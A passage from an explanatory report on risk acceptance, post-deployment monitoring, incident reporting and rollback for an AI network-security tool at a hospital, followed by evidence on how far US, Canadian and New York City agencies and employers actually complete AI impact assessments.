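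| Redesign | The vendor or the group could remove a cause of harm, and the network can wait |
| Reject | A harm exceeds its limit and no available measure would reduce it enough, or another purchase would protect patients better |

Shadow mode can become a way to avoid deciding. The group loses track of the question it meant to answer while paying for a tool that stops nothing. When a group chooses shadow mode, it should therefore record the question, the end date and the results that would lead to each of the other choices.

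Suppose the trial on billing laptops went well, but site managers finished only 14 of the 20 night drills within ten minutes. This evidence supports deployment with limits. The tool may isolate office computers on its own but needs an analyst's approval to lock accounts. On ordinary wards it only raises alerts until the drills succeed, and it may not isolate intensive care devices.

### Counting the risk of not deploying

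Rejecting the tool also leaves patients at risk. The team can estimate that risk the same way it estimates harm from the tool, by multiplying the frequency of attacks by their consequences.

Assume that, without the tool, an attack shuts down the hospital's systems once every ten years and the resulting delays in care cause five serious injuries, an average of 0.5 a year. Simulated attacks suggest that the tool would stop 60% of the attacks that the present defences would miss with automatic isolation everywhere, 40% with automatic isolation of office computers only, and 20% with alerts only.

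| Option | Serious injuries prevented per year | Serious injuries caused per year |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic isolation everywhere | 0.3 | At least 0.3, from intensive care alone |
| Automatic isolation of office computers only | 0.2 | Close to 0 |
| Alerts only | 0.1 | Close to 0 |

On these figures, the limited deployment is the best choice. Isolation everywhere would be better if such attacks came more often than about once every three years. But the ranking also depends on the clinicians' uncertain estimate of how often an outage injures someone. At their lowest figures, the tool would cause only one serious injury in 29 years, and isolation everywhere would be the better choice.

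The group can extend automatic isolation to ordinary wards once the drills succeed. This would provide part of the extra protection without the disputed risk in intensive care, so the executive does not have to settle that dispute now.

The team should keep both columns visible, because a single net figure would hide that the tool might injure one patient while protecting another. The estimate of attacks needs the same scrutiny as the estimate of lockouts, because a head of security who wants the tool can easily imagine a terrible attack. The hospital's own incident records and those of similar hospitals are a better starting point.

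The comparison should include other ways to spend the money. If the licence costs as much as a second night analyst, the tool's benefit is how much more it would contribute than that analyst.

### Who may accept the residual risk

At this hospital, the chief executive should decide whether to accept the risks of deployment, because the decision needs someone with authority over both security and patient care. The head of security should not accept a risk to patients, nor should the medical director alone accept the risk of an intrusion. An operations director could sign for smaller risks, such as a billing clerk losing an hour's work.

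Canada's levels follow a similar principle, while the US memorandum assigns risk acceptance to the lowest appropriate level. A lower-level official usually knows the system better and can act faster, but may also run the project and lack the power to delay it. The case for requiring a senior official's signature is stronger when the harm could kill someone.

The chief executive should sign a short statement naming the harm, the estimate and its range, the limit, the safeguards, and anyone who advised against going ahead. The statement should expire after a year, or earlier if the tool gains new powers. US waivers also need annual confirmation, which makes someone reconsider a decision that might otherwise last as long as the contract. An executive who rejects the tool should sign a similar statement about the attacks that the hospital will remain less able to stop without it.

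The chief executive's signature cannot make an unlawful use lawful. The people who may be hurt are patients, who have not agreed to the risk and mostly will not know about it. That is a good reason to give the patient panel the limits on lockouts, with the sensitive technical details removed, before the chief executive signs.

### How good safeguards fail

Some safeguards fail when they are needed because nobody has tested them. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from its main database. The company had several backup methods, but its regular backups had been failing without anyone noticing, and customers lost about six hours of data. GitLab's published review found that nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so. The hospital could make the same mistake with its reconnection procedure,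 which might look adequate until a site manager tries it at night and finds that the password has expired.

Approval conditions also need owners. If the executive approves the tool "subject to staff training", the security team may expect the wards to arrange the training while the wards wait for an invitation. The tool then goes live on schedule with the condition unmet. It is better to tie each condition to a permission, so that, for example, the network team leaves the tool's access to ward computers switched off until the night operations manager signs off the drills.

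A deployment date fixed before the assessment can undermine all of this. Suppose the licence for the hospital's older software ends on 1 March and the vendor's installers arrive on 15 February. If the team finds in late January that the exclusion list doesn't work, redesigning or rejecting the tool would leave the network without a detector. Under that pressure, people tend to lower a rating or describe an untested measure as "in place". The group can avoid this by extending the old licence by three months before the assessment begins and making payment to the vendor depend on the decision to deploy. The group should include the cost of the extension in the price of the tool from the start.

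## Monitoring in use and reopening the assessment

Suppose the hospital's chief executive approves the limited deployment, with automatic isolation for office computers only, based on a few months of trials. The trial figures may no longer be accurate if the vendor supplies a new model or new infusion pumps arrive, and the group will notice only if someone keeps measuring.

### From assumptions to indicators

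The team should mark every assumption in the assessment that would change the decision if false. Each one needs a measure, a threshold, an owner and a response chosen in advance. The response is easy to leave out. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that one expert at a 2025 workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring had detected an anomaly.

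The hospital's table might look like this:

| Assumption | Measure | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts have time to read every alert | Alerts a day, averaged over a week (39 expected) | Above 55 or below 25 | Head of security operations | Find the source of the extra alerts, or check that the tool still receives all its data |
| About half of the alerts are correct | Precision in a random sample of 200 alerts a month, judged by two analysts who cannot see the tool's verdict (49% expected) | Below 40% | Head of security operations | Compare with the number of false alerts, then adjust the tool or reopen the assessment |
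| The tool seldom isolates a harmless device | Wrongful isolations of office computers a month (10 expected) | 20 in a month, or a single clinical device | Patient safety manager | Switch off automatic isolation until the team knows the cause |
| Staff can reverse a mistake quickly | Time from isolation until the user can work again | Any case over one hour | Night operations manager | Review the case, and allow isolation only in office hours after a second one |
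| No group of staff loses access far more often than others | Wrongful account locks | Two a month per 1,000 staff, or six in 12 months among the 100 agency nurses | Director of nursing | Require a second analyst's approval for that group while the team looks for the cause |

The lower limit on alerts is there because a week with few alerts may mean that part of the network has stopped sending data to the tool.

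Precision can fall even when the tool works as well as before. If malicious events drop from 20 a day to 10, the tool raises about half as many true alerts but the same number of false ones, and precision falls from 49% to about 32%. The team should look at the number of false alerts first. If it is still about 20 a day, precision has fallen because the attacks have changed, and the tool is probably working as before.

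An average reversal time can hide the case that matters. If nine isolations last two minutes each and one lasts 90 minutes, the average is less than 11 minutes.

Wrongful locks in small groups need to be counted over a longer period. The limit of two a month per 1,000 staff works out to 0.2 a month for 100 agency nurses, so a single wrongful lock would put them at five times the limit for that month. Over 12 months, the limit is 2.4 locks. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, six or more would occur by chance in only about 4% of years, so six is a reasonable point at which to act.

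To find out whether people who use assistive software lose access more often, the group has to identify them, which may reveal a disability. The amended AI Act allows such checks even for AI systems that are not high-risk. Under the new Article 4a, in the text from the Future of Life Institute, a deployer may process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The group may use sensitive data only if other data, such as anonymised records, would not be enough. It may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

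Some indicators will cross their thresholds by chance. Vadlamani and colleagues treat auditing deployed AI as a statistical problem, in which auditors use incomplete and noisy observations to estimate the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit. Suppose each of the hospital's five indicators has a 1% chance of a false warning every month. Over a year, the group would make 60 checks and have a 45% chance of at least one false warning. A sensible rule is to investigate after one warning and reopen the assessment after two in a row. An isolated clinical device is an exception, because a single case shows that a safeguard has failed.

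The tool's actions can also destroy evidence. Once it isolates a computer, nobody sees whether the suspicious traffic would have turned into an attack. The group should save the computer's memory and recent logs before anyone restarts it, and have an analyst examine a sample of these cases thoroughly.

### Counting the attacks that the tool misses

A missed attack produces no alert, so none of these indicators would reveal one. Analysts could check a random sample of the events that the tool did not flag. As in a trial with no failures, a clean sample only sets an upper limit on the miss rate. After *n* checks without an attack, the 95% limit is about 3/*n*. Srivastava gives the exact counts as 29 clean checks for a rate below 10%, 299 for below 1%, and 2,995 for below 0.1%.

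At the hospital, a limit of 0.1% is useless because it would allow 2,000 missed attacks a day on a network with only 20 malicious events a day. A tool that performs as expected detects 95% of those events, so it misses one a day, or about one in 2 million. To rule out a miss rate of one in 2 million, analysts would need to make some 6 million checks without finding an attack, which would take 500,000 hours at five minutes each. Even a tool that performed exactly as expected would probably fail this test, because a sample of 6 million would contain about three attacks.

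Testers can get round this by creating attacks themselves, because they then know how many there were. Suppose they run 200 simulated attacks a month. At a detection rate of 95%, the tool should catch 190 of them, and the standard error, which measures the variation due to chance, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 1.54 percentage points.

A fall to 90% is a drop of five points, or about 3.2 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce.

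The group still has to choose how few catches should set off a warning. If it investigates whenever the tool catches 182 or fewer, it will have a false warning in about one month in 80. If the true rate has fallen to 90%, the test will detect the fall in about seven months out of ten. The group could miss such a fall one month, but it would seldom miss it two months in a row.

The overall detection rate can also hide a failure against one kind of attack. Suppose the 200 attacks include 20 of each of ten kinds, and detection of one kind falls from 95% to 70%. The overall rate drops by only 2.5 points, or 1.6 standard errors. Separate figures for each kind would show the tool missing about six of those 20 attacks instead of one, which is hard to overlook. The group should also leave simulated attacks out of its precision figure, because the 190 correct alerts they add each month would raise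 it from 49% to 56%.

The main limit of this method is that simulated attacks may not resemble real ones. Testers mostly repeat known techniques, whereas an intruder may choose a new one. A fall in the score is therefore better evidence than a steady score. If the tool stops catching attacks it used to catch, something has changed, but a steady 95% is weak evidence of how well it catches attacks that nobody has simulated.

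A vendor that knows the test can also tune its product to pass. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this problem, known as Goodhart's law, along with the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to find. The group could replace a fifth of its scenarios every month and keep the rest for comparison. It should not tell the vendor which are which.

Real attacks that the tool missed sometimes come to light later, through a ransom note, a call from the police, the older software or an analyst who searches for intruders. The group should record each one and find out why the tool raised no alert. The number recorded is only a minimum, because nobody knows how many other missed attacks remain undiscovered.

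### Why monitoring is difficult in practice

Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025 for their NIST report. They sorted what they found into six kinds of monitoring: whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what its wider effects are.

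Compared with this list, the hospital's table has a gap, because none of its five indicators covers compliance. The group's legal position depends on managers not receiving staff risk scores, so the group should add a count of how often anyone exports data about named employees to a person outside the security team. The expected count is zero, and the group should take the question back to the lawyers after a single case.

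Several of the obstacles in the report would affect the hospital:

- **Scattered logs.** The tool records when it isolated a computer, the help desk records the complaint, and the network switches record the reconnection. If the tool's log shows a device back online at 3:12 but the nurse could not log in until 3:31, the tool's own figure is 19 minutes too low. The group has to combine the logs and set all the clocks to the same time.
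- **Rapid releases.** Participants described the difficulty of keeping up with vendors and making sure that they could monitor new features before switching them on.
- **Feedback from users.** People tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or only unhappy people answer them. The hospital would learn more by phoning a random sample of the staff who lost access.
- **Privacy.** To check whether the tool treats staff fairly, the group has to keep more data about them. Most of the monthly figures need only counts, so few people should see the names.
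- **Cost and skills.** Participants mentioned the expense of thorough monitoring, and the difficulty of hiring experts. One warned that an organisation without enough of them could develop blind spots and become overconfident.

Participants also disagreed about, or did not know, who should monitor a system and how often. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The hospital can monitor different indicators at different intervals. Software can check for an isolated clinical device every second, and analysts can review precision monthly, but differences between staff groups are meaningful only when measured over a year.

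The NIST report collects expert opinion and does not measure how common each obstacle is. It deals mainly with generative AI, so a team that runs an older kind of detector may find some of the problems easier. But comments about how people interact with AI made up a larger share of the workshop material than of the published research, which suggests that researchers may be neglecting a subject that practitioners worry about. For the hospital, that subject includes whether analysts still read the evidence before they approve a lock.

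### How information travels under the AI Act

The AI Act links the deployer's monitoring to the developer's only for high-risk systems, and on the facts so far the hospital tool is not one. If the vendor sold a version for evaluating staff, these monitoring duties would apply to that version once the rules for such uses begin on 2 December 2027.

The process starts with the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must monitor the system on the basis of the developer's instructions, pass on relevant information to the developer, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Two situations require more:

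- If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when people follow the instructions, it must tell the developer or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use.
- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the developer, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the developer, it has to take over the reporting itself.

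The EU duty to suspend covers "the use of that system", while the US memorandum lets an agency switch off just the AI functionality. An EU hospital might therefore have to stop using its whole detector, which is a good reason to keep another one ready.

*Article 72*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the developer to have its own monitoring system. The developer must collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime, including data from deployers, to check that the AI system still complies. The European Commission's *Recital 155* adds that, where relevant, monitoring should cover how the AI system interacts with other AI systems, devices and software. For instance, when the tool isolates one server, a backup program may send its data to another, and the tool may then flag the second server for the sudden traffic. Neither vendor would find this problem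 by testing only its own product.

The developer describes its monitoring in a plan that is part of the technical documentation. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission must adopt guidance on the plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027. That leaves developers three months before the rules for Annex III uses begin.

The developer must also report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters for a security tool, which will rarely injure anyone itself but can delay the person who gives a drug.

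The developer has to report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives these final deadlines, counted from when the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
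| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The developer may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. If its investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, it must tell the authorities first. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

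Reporting differs in some cases. A company that develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it usually reports incidents to the EU's AI Office. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own incident reporting rules.

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so the postponement of the high-risk rules leaves it with nothing to cover yet, although many guides give 2 August 2026 as its start date. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025, according to 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025), and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the draft addresses how incident reports under Article 73 interact with those under other EU laws.

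The last step is to use the information from monitoring to update the impact assessment. Article 27(2), quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires a deployer to update the assessment's information if it "considers that" any of the listed elements has changed or is out of date. This covers changes in the people affected and in human oversight as well as in the software. But the duty depends on the deployer's own judgement and has no fixed schedule, so it may never be triggered if the deployer doesn't check for changes. The article also does not expressly require the deployer to notify the authority again after an update.

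### One incident and the reports it requires

The hospital's vendor already has reporting duties under a different law. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products, with or without AI, to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

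Suppose that at 2 a.m. an intruder exploits an unknown flaw in the tool's control panel. The network switches block any attempt to isolate a ward computer, but the intruder can approve account locks and locks out 60 nurses. While the on-call analyst is driving in, the intruder copies patient records. One patient receives a drug late and is seriously injured.

| Law | Does it apply? | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
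|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, because an attacker exploited a flaw in the product | The vendor, through one online platform, to the national incident response team and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, and 14 days after a fix is available |
| NIS2 Directive | Yes, if it covers this hospital | The hospital, to the national response team or authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, and a final report a month later |
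| General Data Protection Regulation | Yes, because the intruder copied patient records | The hospital, to the data protection authority and, if the risk to them is high, the patients | 72 hours for the authority, and without undue delay for patients |
| AI Act, Articles 26 and 73 | No, because the tool is not high-risk | For a high-risk tool, the hospital would tell the vendor and the authority, and the vendor would report to the authority | Immediately for the hospital, and 15 days for the vendor, or 10 if the patient dies |

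The hospital should prepare one factual record for all these reports, listing the time of each event, the software version and the number of people affected. It should phone the vendor at once, because the vendor may not know about the attack and cannot warn other customers until it does.

Now suppose there was no intruder. The tool wrongly flags a nurse as a threat, a tired analyst approves the lockout, and the same patient suffers the same injury. The vendor probably does not have to report this under the Cyber Resilience Act, because nobody exploited a flaw and the product's own security was intact. The hospital might have to report the disruption under NIS2 if it is serious enough. The AI Act still does not apply. A wrongful lockout is the harm most closely tied to the tool's own classifications, yet it carries the weakest reporting duties of any event in this case. The group should tell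 the vendor anyway and rely on its contract to learn of similar mistakes at other hospitals.

### Scheduled reviews in Canada and continuing monitoring in the United States

Canada and the US federal government both require a schedule for reopening the assessment, which Article 27 does not.

| | EU, Article 27 | Canada | US, M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | No schedule | Yes, at intervals that the department chooses | Yes, on a schedule written into the assessment |
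| Event that requires an update | The deployer considers a listed element changed or out of date | A change in the system's functionality or scope | A significant modification of the system |
| Link to monitoring | A separate duty in Article 26 | Departments can use monitoring and reporting to set the schedule | Monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its context and its data |

The Government of Canada suggests more frequent reviews when a system handles a high volume of cases, affects many clients, works in an environment that changes quickly, or has an impact level of 3 or 4. By analogy, at least the conditions on case volume and changing environment would apply to the hospital tool. But the guidance sets no minimum frequency, so two departments with similar systems may choose very different intervals.

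The US memorandum puts more weight on what happens between reviews. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), a copy in an online collection of AI policies, requires agencies to test high-impact AI and have people review it periodically, "where feasible", for harm to its performance or security. It also defines a significant modification as an update to the AI, or to the conditions or context of its use, that alters its impact so much that earlier evaluations, training or documents would mislead people.

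That definition works well as a practical test. Suppose the hospital cuts its night shift from one on-call analyst to none. The assessment's estimate of how long a lockout lasts is now badly wrong, and anyone who relied on it would be misled. But a department that read Canada's rule on functionality narrowly might wait for the next scheduled review, because the software has not changed. A group that adopts the American test should still keep a fixed review date, because some changes are too gradual to notice.

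### What should reopen the assessment

Rao and colleagues list the criteria for re-evaluation among the field's unsettled questions. The hospital group can still set its own criteria, and it should do so before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad figure.

| Trigger | Hospital example | What happens at once | What the team reassesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor model update | The vendor replaces the language model that reads alerts | The new version runs in shadow mode | Detection, false alarms and differences between staff groups |
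| New powers | Managers want the tool to isolate ward computers | The power stays off | The harms on those wards, the safeguards and the residual risk |
| New population | The group takes over a maternity hospital | The tool only raises alerts there | Who could be hurt, how staff work and how long care can continue without a computer |
| Drift | New infusion pumps begin to produce 2% of all events | Analysts check a sample of alerts about the pumps | The false-positive rate, if the sample looks unusual |
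| Incident | A wrongful lock delays a patient's drug | Account locks stop until the team has reviewed the case | The likelihood of that harm, and the safeguard that failed |

Drift warrants a milder response than the others. Software can detect a change in the data long before anyone knows whether the tool has become less accurate, and often it has not. If the group suspended the tool every time a new kind of device appeared, it would lose protection for no good reason.

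Reopening the assessment does not have to mean starting again. Srivastava suggests recording which parts of a system each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change affects only the evidence connected to it. Though untested, the method suits a product that changes often. If the vendor replaces the model, the hospital's records might change as follows:

| Evidence | Dependence on the model | Status after the change |
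|---|---|---|
| Detection rate in simulated attacks | Critical | Invalid until testers repeat the attacks |
| How often analysts refuse a false request | Moderate, because a new model explains its requests differently | Usable for current powers until a set date, but not for new ones |
| The switches refuse commands for unlisted devices | Slight | Valid once an engineer confirms that nothing has changed |
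| Times in the night reconnection drills | None | Still valid |

This saves the group from repeating 20 drills after a change that could not have affected their results, and it stops the vendor from relying on old detection results for a new model. The dependence column is the weak point, because a team may overlook a connection. Srivastava's rule requires retesting any evidence with no recorded dependencies after a change larger than a patch, which gives the team a reason to fill in the column.

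Small updates can also add up. The vendor may change its detection rules every day, and no single change would justify a review, but after six months the tool could behave quite differently from the one the group tested. Srivastava's method does not model this accumulation and leaves each organisation to set its own limit. The monthly simulated attacks should catch much of it. In case they miss something, the group can repeat the replay on its own stored data every six months and compare the results with the original ones. It should also repeat the whole assessment each year, before the chief executive's acceptance of the residual risk expires.

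### Rolling back and retiring the tool

When something goes wrong, the group can withdraw the tool's power to act, return to the previous version, or go back to the older software. Withdrawing the power to act is usually the best first step because the tool keeps raising alerts, and the change takes effect in seconds if the network team makes it at the switches and in the staff directory.

Returning to an earlier version is risky if the latest update repaired a flaw that intruders are exploiting, because the rollback reopens it. If the tool runs on a model in the vendor's data centre, the vendor may have withdrawn the old version. Before each major update, the group should ask how long the previous version will remain available and try a rollback on a few office computers.

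Stopping automatic actions should require less authority than restarting them. The on-call analyst and the night site manager should each be able to switch them off without asking anyone, because a delay could hurt a patient, while an unnecessary stop only somewhat slows the response to intruders. Restarting should require the agreement of both the head of security operations and the patient safety manager, who must record the cause and what has changed. Before any rollback, the analyst should save the logs, the settings and the version number, or investigators may be unable to work out what happened.

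A rollback, like a period in shadow mode, should have an end date, because the assessment's estimate of attacks prevented is too high until the tool regains its powers.

At some point the group will retire the tool, perhaps because the vendor stops issuing security updates or a better product appears. The replacement needs its own assessment and should run alongside the old tool until it has passed its tests. The group then has some work left to do:

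- Delete the account that let the tool isolate computers and lock users, because an intruder who found it could use those powers with nobody watching.
- Close the vendor's remote connection, and get written confirmation that the vendor has deleted the group's data.
- Delete the behaviour profiles of staff, unless an open investigation needs them.
- Keep the logs for as long as the law requires or a patient or employee could still bring a claim.
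- Tell the wards which lockout procedures no longer apply.

The team should close the assessment by writing the actual figures beside the predicted ones. If it expected 10 wrongful isolations a month and the tool caused 25, it will know how much to trust a similar estimate for the next tool.

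## Whether assessments are done and what they change

There is a fair amount of evidence on whether organisations carry out assessments, but much less on whether those assessments make anyone safer. It is easy to confuse the two, because a government can publish hundreds of completed forms without changing any system.

### The US deadline of 3 April 2026

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for each high-impact use of AI or end that use. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters at FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked 28 agencies what they had done and looked at the agencies' inventories, the lists of AI uses that they must publish at least once a year.

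| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its inventory listed |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All practices in place, and non-compliant uses paused or ended | One high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | It had complied | Details of safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Safeguards in place for its one high-impact use | Monitoring procedures unfinished and no completed independent review |
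| State | No uses decommissioned | One high-impact pilot retired; no information on appeals for the other two uses |
| Environmental Protection | Still confirming the status of its uses | One use reclassified as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use not yet compliant |
| Energy | No reply | Both deployed high-impact uses reclassified |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice and Homeland Security | No reply | No updated inventory |

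NASA's answer suggested better compliance than its own inventory showed, so a survey of agencies alone would have overstated it. VA's completed inventory entries record that staff tested a tool, but a reader often cannot tell how well they tested it.

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 as high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). VA had 215 of the 445. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That figure comes from the 2025 inventories, so agencies may have filled some gaps by the deadline, and an empty field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing.

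Homeland Security's inventory includes Mobile Fortify, an app that matches faces and fingerprints to government records, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using in May 2025. In January 2026, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, ICE was still working on the app's impact assessment and monitoring procedures, and had set up neither a fail-safe nor an appeal process. The assessment therefore came too late to inform the decision to start using the app.

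The department posted its updated inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department had by then generally filled in the sections on safeguards. But ICE had moved a tool that reads licence plates back to "pilot", though it had been operational since September 2025. Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress", and gave no reason for the change.

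### How systems leave the high-impact category

An agency that cannot meet the minimum practices can waive one of them or reclassify the use as not high-impact. Agencies seem to reclassify uses far more often than they grant waivers.

In 2025, 17 of 20 agency compliance plans described a process for granting waivers, but none reported having granted one, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*. After the April deadline, FedScoop found that the Department of Energy was using a waiver of the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it is unclear why it needed a waiver.

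Brookings could match more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had placed in the strictest category in 2024, 175 stayed there and 32 moved out, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Agencies justified more than half of these removals by saying that the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses moved into the category.

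Some downgrades are surely correct. The two that Energy reclassified were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a scientist who uses Copilot to edit a memo has little need for an appeal process. But a general-purpose assistant can also do high-stakes work. VA lets clinicians enter patient information into two chat tools, Copilot Chat and its own VA GPT. VA leaders compared the tools to search engines and did not class them as high-impact. The department's inspector general found that 79 of 135 instructions staff had shared for use with such tools were clinical. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) recommended evaluating the tools as high-impact, and VA's health leadership agreed.

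In January, Homeland Security listed 51 active high-impact uses. It listed another 46 that the White House memorandum presumes to be high-impact but that the department decided were not. Its usual reason was that the tool only supports a decision. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, disputes this reasoning. One of her examples is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border and alerts agents. The department says the AI "merely alerts" them. She replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

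Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, but the memorandum's wording supports her argument about the towers. Its test is whether the output is "a" principal basis, so there can be more than one, and it covers AI with human oversight. She also argues more broadly that nobody who has read an AI's output can then decide independently of it. Taken literally, that would put almost every tool in the high-impact category. A narrower test would be whether the person can see the cases the tool did not flag. A hospital analyst who could search the network without the tool would depend on it less than a border agent depends on the tower.

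Agencies already place some security tools in their strictest category and leave others out. VA's high-impact list includes "Forescout: AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement", which sounds very much like the hospital tool. In December 2024 CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, listed seven active AI uses and placed none in the strictest category of the time. Two of them look for anomalies in network data and pass them to analysts. These examples fit a distinction between tools that alert people and tools that act on their own, but two agencies working under different memoranda are too few to show that the government applies it consistently.

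Classification also varies between departments. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 271 uses in 2024 and placed four in the strictest category, according to Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). A year later, VA placed 215 of its 367 uses in the strictest category. Part of the difference is that VA runs hospitals and uses many AI medical devices. New guidance may widen such gaps. In August 2026 the federal personnel office said that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact (Alder, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026).

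A downgrade can also remove information from the public record. Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity app for travellers without explanation and deleted the safeguard information it had published. In another entry, the department did explain why it had downgraded a visa database. Agencies could easily publish a reason for every downgrade and keep the old entry visible.

In September 2026, Homeland Security also allowed its chief AI officer to waive any requirement in the department's own AI directive, even a prohibition, according to Wilkinson (2026), *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that the directive does not provide for independent review, public notice or an expiry date for waivers. The White House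 memorandum still limits waivers of its minimum practices, so the new power probably matters most for rules found only in the directive, such as a ban on improper large-scale surveillance.

### What the inventories leave out

All these figures depend on lists that agencies compile themselves. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the IRS, the tax agency, found 126 active uses in the agency's internal inventory in June 2025. The IRS could withhold 65 of them from the public as sensitive or as exempt research. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the AI would benefit the agency, and several tools for building criminal cases were missing. In November 2022, the IRS began work on a tool that looks for possible insider threats among users of its systems, but it did not list the tool until June 2025.

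In February 2024 GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses in Homeland Security's inventory was not AI. A later audit by the department's inspector general found 66 uses that officials had left out of public reporting without formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). A compliance rate calculated from a public inventory therefore omits an unknown number of systems.

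An agency can also comply fully with guidance that has gaps. Two days after the IRS review, GAO published a second *Artificial Intelligence* report, on privacy. It found that the White House budget office's guidance did not fully address eight of ten challenges that experts had identified. One of the eight is how to cover AI in the privacy impact assessments that agencies already write.

### Canada's published assessments

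By February 2021, ten months after Canada began requiring algorithmic impact assessments for new systems, its departments had published only one, which the Treasury Board itself had submitted. Borthwick (2021) reported this in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, citing a Globe and Mail investigation. The Department of National Defence had used two AI hiring services without an algorithmic or privacy impact assessment. It said it had not done the algorithmic assessment because AI did not make the final hiring decisions, much the same argument that US agencies now use.

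It is less clear than critics assumed that National Defence broke the rules. The department's explanation was weak, because the directive covers systems that help to make a decision as well as those that make it alone. But at the time the directive applied only to services for people outside government, so it was doubtful that it covered recruitment. Bitar and colleagues treated this limit as one of the directive's main gaps.

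Departments had published five assessments by the time Bitar and colleagues carried out the directive's third review. They suggested that the pandemic had diverted staff, that some departments may not have known about the directive, and that it did not cover older systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action, although its rules allow financial penalties for serious non-compliance. The directive had to be reviewed every six months, which left officials with very few new assessments to learn from each time. The team proposed reviewing it every two years and publishing each assessment before the system goes live.

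The total had reached 22 by August 2024, and nearly half concerned systems at the immigration department, according to Kaye. A register compiled that year by Joanna Redden's team at Western University listed about 300 uses of AI and automation in the federal government. The government's own register, launched in late 2025, lists more than 400 AI systems. Both registers include research projects, office tools and other systems outside the directive, so 22 divided by 300, or 7%, is not a compliance rate. Calculating one would require the number of systems built or bought since April 2020 that help to make administrative decisions, which neither total provides.

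### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful comparison because it requires private companies to publish information about their assessments. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary. The city has enforced this rule since July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices to job applicants.

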